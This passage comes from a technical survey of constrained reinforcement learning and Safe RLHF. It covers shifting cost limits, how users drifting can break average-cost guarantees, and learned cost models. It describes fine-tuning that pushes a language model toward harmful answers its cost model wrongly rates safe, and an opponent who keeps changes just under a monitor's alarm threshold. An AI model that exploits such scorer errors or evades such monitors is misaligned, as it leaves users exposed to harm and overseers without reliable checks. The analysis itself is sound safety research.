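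Few experiments change the cost function or the limit. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the distribution of costs changes between planned phases, and the multiplier rises by 0.01 after each episode that violates the constraint and falls by 0.01 after each one that doesn't. The fast/slow agent would need 80 such violations in a row to raise its multiplier by 0.8 and switch. If the cost had jumped to +1 and the same increase were needed, the switch would take just as long, because the step is fixed. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts training with a loose limit and steadily lowers it to the real one, so that the agent can explore first. The designer controls this change, so it is much easier to handle than a limit that moves without warning.

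Some researchers avoid retraining by using safe in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network with fixed weights adapts to a new task by reading the record of its recent episodes. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such agents to keep within a budget that they receive as an input. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its agent on a range of budgets. The agent met most of them, and violations occurred mainly when the budget was close to zero, the range that matters most for harms that must never happen.

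Adaptive multipliers have had mixed results in this setting. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one on the same network. In one navigation task, the adaptive multiplier achieved higher reward and lower cost. In another, it reduced the violation rate by 0.023 but also reduced reward. For a four-legged robot, it raised both reward and cost.

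### Language models and learned costs

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns from people's preferences and scores the answers. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective as

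maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL, subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ.

Here x is a user's prompt, y is the model's answer, r and c are the two learned scores, and τ is the limit on harm. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. Both expectations are averages over one fixed distribution of prompts. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the original aim is to keep the cost of each answer below the limit, and that limiting the average cost instead is a relaxation that makes training feasible.

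#### When the users change

A language model can start to violate the limit on average cost without changing. Suppose the limit is 0, 2% of prompts lead to answers with a cost of 10, and the rest lead to answers with a cost of −0.5. The average cost is −0.29, so the model meets the limit. If the share of dangerous prompts rises to 6%, the average becomes +0.13 and the model violates the limit, although it answers each prompt as before. The multiplier cannot correct for this, because it stopped adjusting when fine-tuning ended. Even at 2%, the model meets the limit only because the harmless answers offset the one answer in 50 that is very harmful.

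*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a language model against a deliberately pessimistic cost to add a safety margin, then uses separate data to test whether the constraint holds with high confidence. The method made three small language models both more harmless and more helpful than earlier methods did. This confidence depends on the test prompts being a sample of what users will ask, so it has to be re-established when users start asking something else.

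Keeping the trade-off between reward and cost adjustable after training may help. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and applies this trade-off while the model generates its answer. A developer could then increase the penalty for harm without retraining the model, but somebody would still have to notice that the penalty was too low.

#### When the cost model is wrong

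Theorems about stochastic constraints assume that the observed costs are correct on average. A learned cost model can make the same error every time, and averaging more observations won't remove it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model in Safe RLHF on these grounds. That model is trained on judgements of which of two answers is more harmful, which determine only the difference between the two scores, not which scores should count as safe. It can therefore give a harmless answer an unsafe score because the other answer in the pair was even more harmless. Its scores also depend more on alarming keywords than on what the answer means.

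The replacement cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* learns from answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and agrees with human judgments on about 92% of the test set. Fine-tuning moves the language model towards answers with high reward and low estimated cost, which include harmful answers that the cost model wrongly accepts. In the terms of the theory, the estimation error depends on the policy, so the cost model's error rate on the language model's answers can rise during training even if the users and the cost model stay the same.

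In published comparisons, the estimated cost is an imperfect guide to harmlessness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports an average cost of −2.97 for Safe RLHF and −3.03 for its own method. Despite this tiny difference, evaluators judging harmlessness preferred the new method's answers to the starting model's 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

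The experiment was also a mild test of the constraint. PPO trained on helpfulness alone beat the starting model on harmlessness 60.7% of the time, because helpful answers in the data tended to be harmless too. A tougher experiment would change the mix of prompts during training, or let attackers search for prompts where the cost model is wrong, then measure how long the violations last.

### Choosing an assumption

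A designer can choose an assumption based on what makes the costs uncertain. The guarantees in the table omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on problem size. B is the total change in the problem from episode to episode.

| Source of uncertainty | Assumption that fits | What it can guarantee | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Stochastic constraints | Regret and positive violation of order √T | Recent average cost differs from the older average by more than noise can explain |
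| Drifting users | Limited total change B | Regret against a moving benchmark and cumulative violation of order B^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Estimates from successive windows differ by more than B allows |
| Changed rules, announced | Stochastic constraints between changes, with a restart at each one | Order √T for each stretch between changes | Costs move between announcements |
| Strategic opponents | Adversarial constraints | Cumulative violation of order √T and a fraction of the benchmark's reward | No policy keeps any slack in every episode, or the opponent's response depends on the agent's earlier choices |
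| A learned cost model with systematic errors | None of these | Low estimated cost, but not low harm | People who check the agent's recent answers disagree with the scores |

If a rule changes without an announcement, a bound on the total change B fits better than restarts, because one lasting change adds little to B. Corruption bounds of order √T + C, where C is the total departure from normal costs, suit brief exceptions such as three foggy days a year.

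The sign of failure for sensor noise is easy to monitor. Suppose the costs in the opening simulation were noisy but had the same averages, and an engineer compared the last 100 costs of *fast* with the 5,000 before the change. With confidence widths of 5.92/√N, which are wide enough for a million such comparisons, the engineer would detect a change once the two averages differed by about 0.68. That would take about 68 unsafe episodes, whereas the multiplier agent needs 160 to switch and the averaging agent never switches.

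A smaller change takes longer to detect. If the cost of the fast action rose by only 0.3, the last 100 episodes would usually not be enough to tell the change from noise, and the engineer would need to compare the last 1,000. The alarm would then sound after about 900 episodes. An opponent who knew the length of the window could keep each change just too small to trigger the alarm. Under bandit feedback, the check also works only while the agent keeps choosing the fast action.
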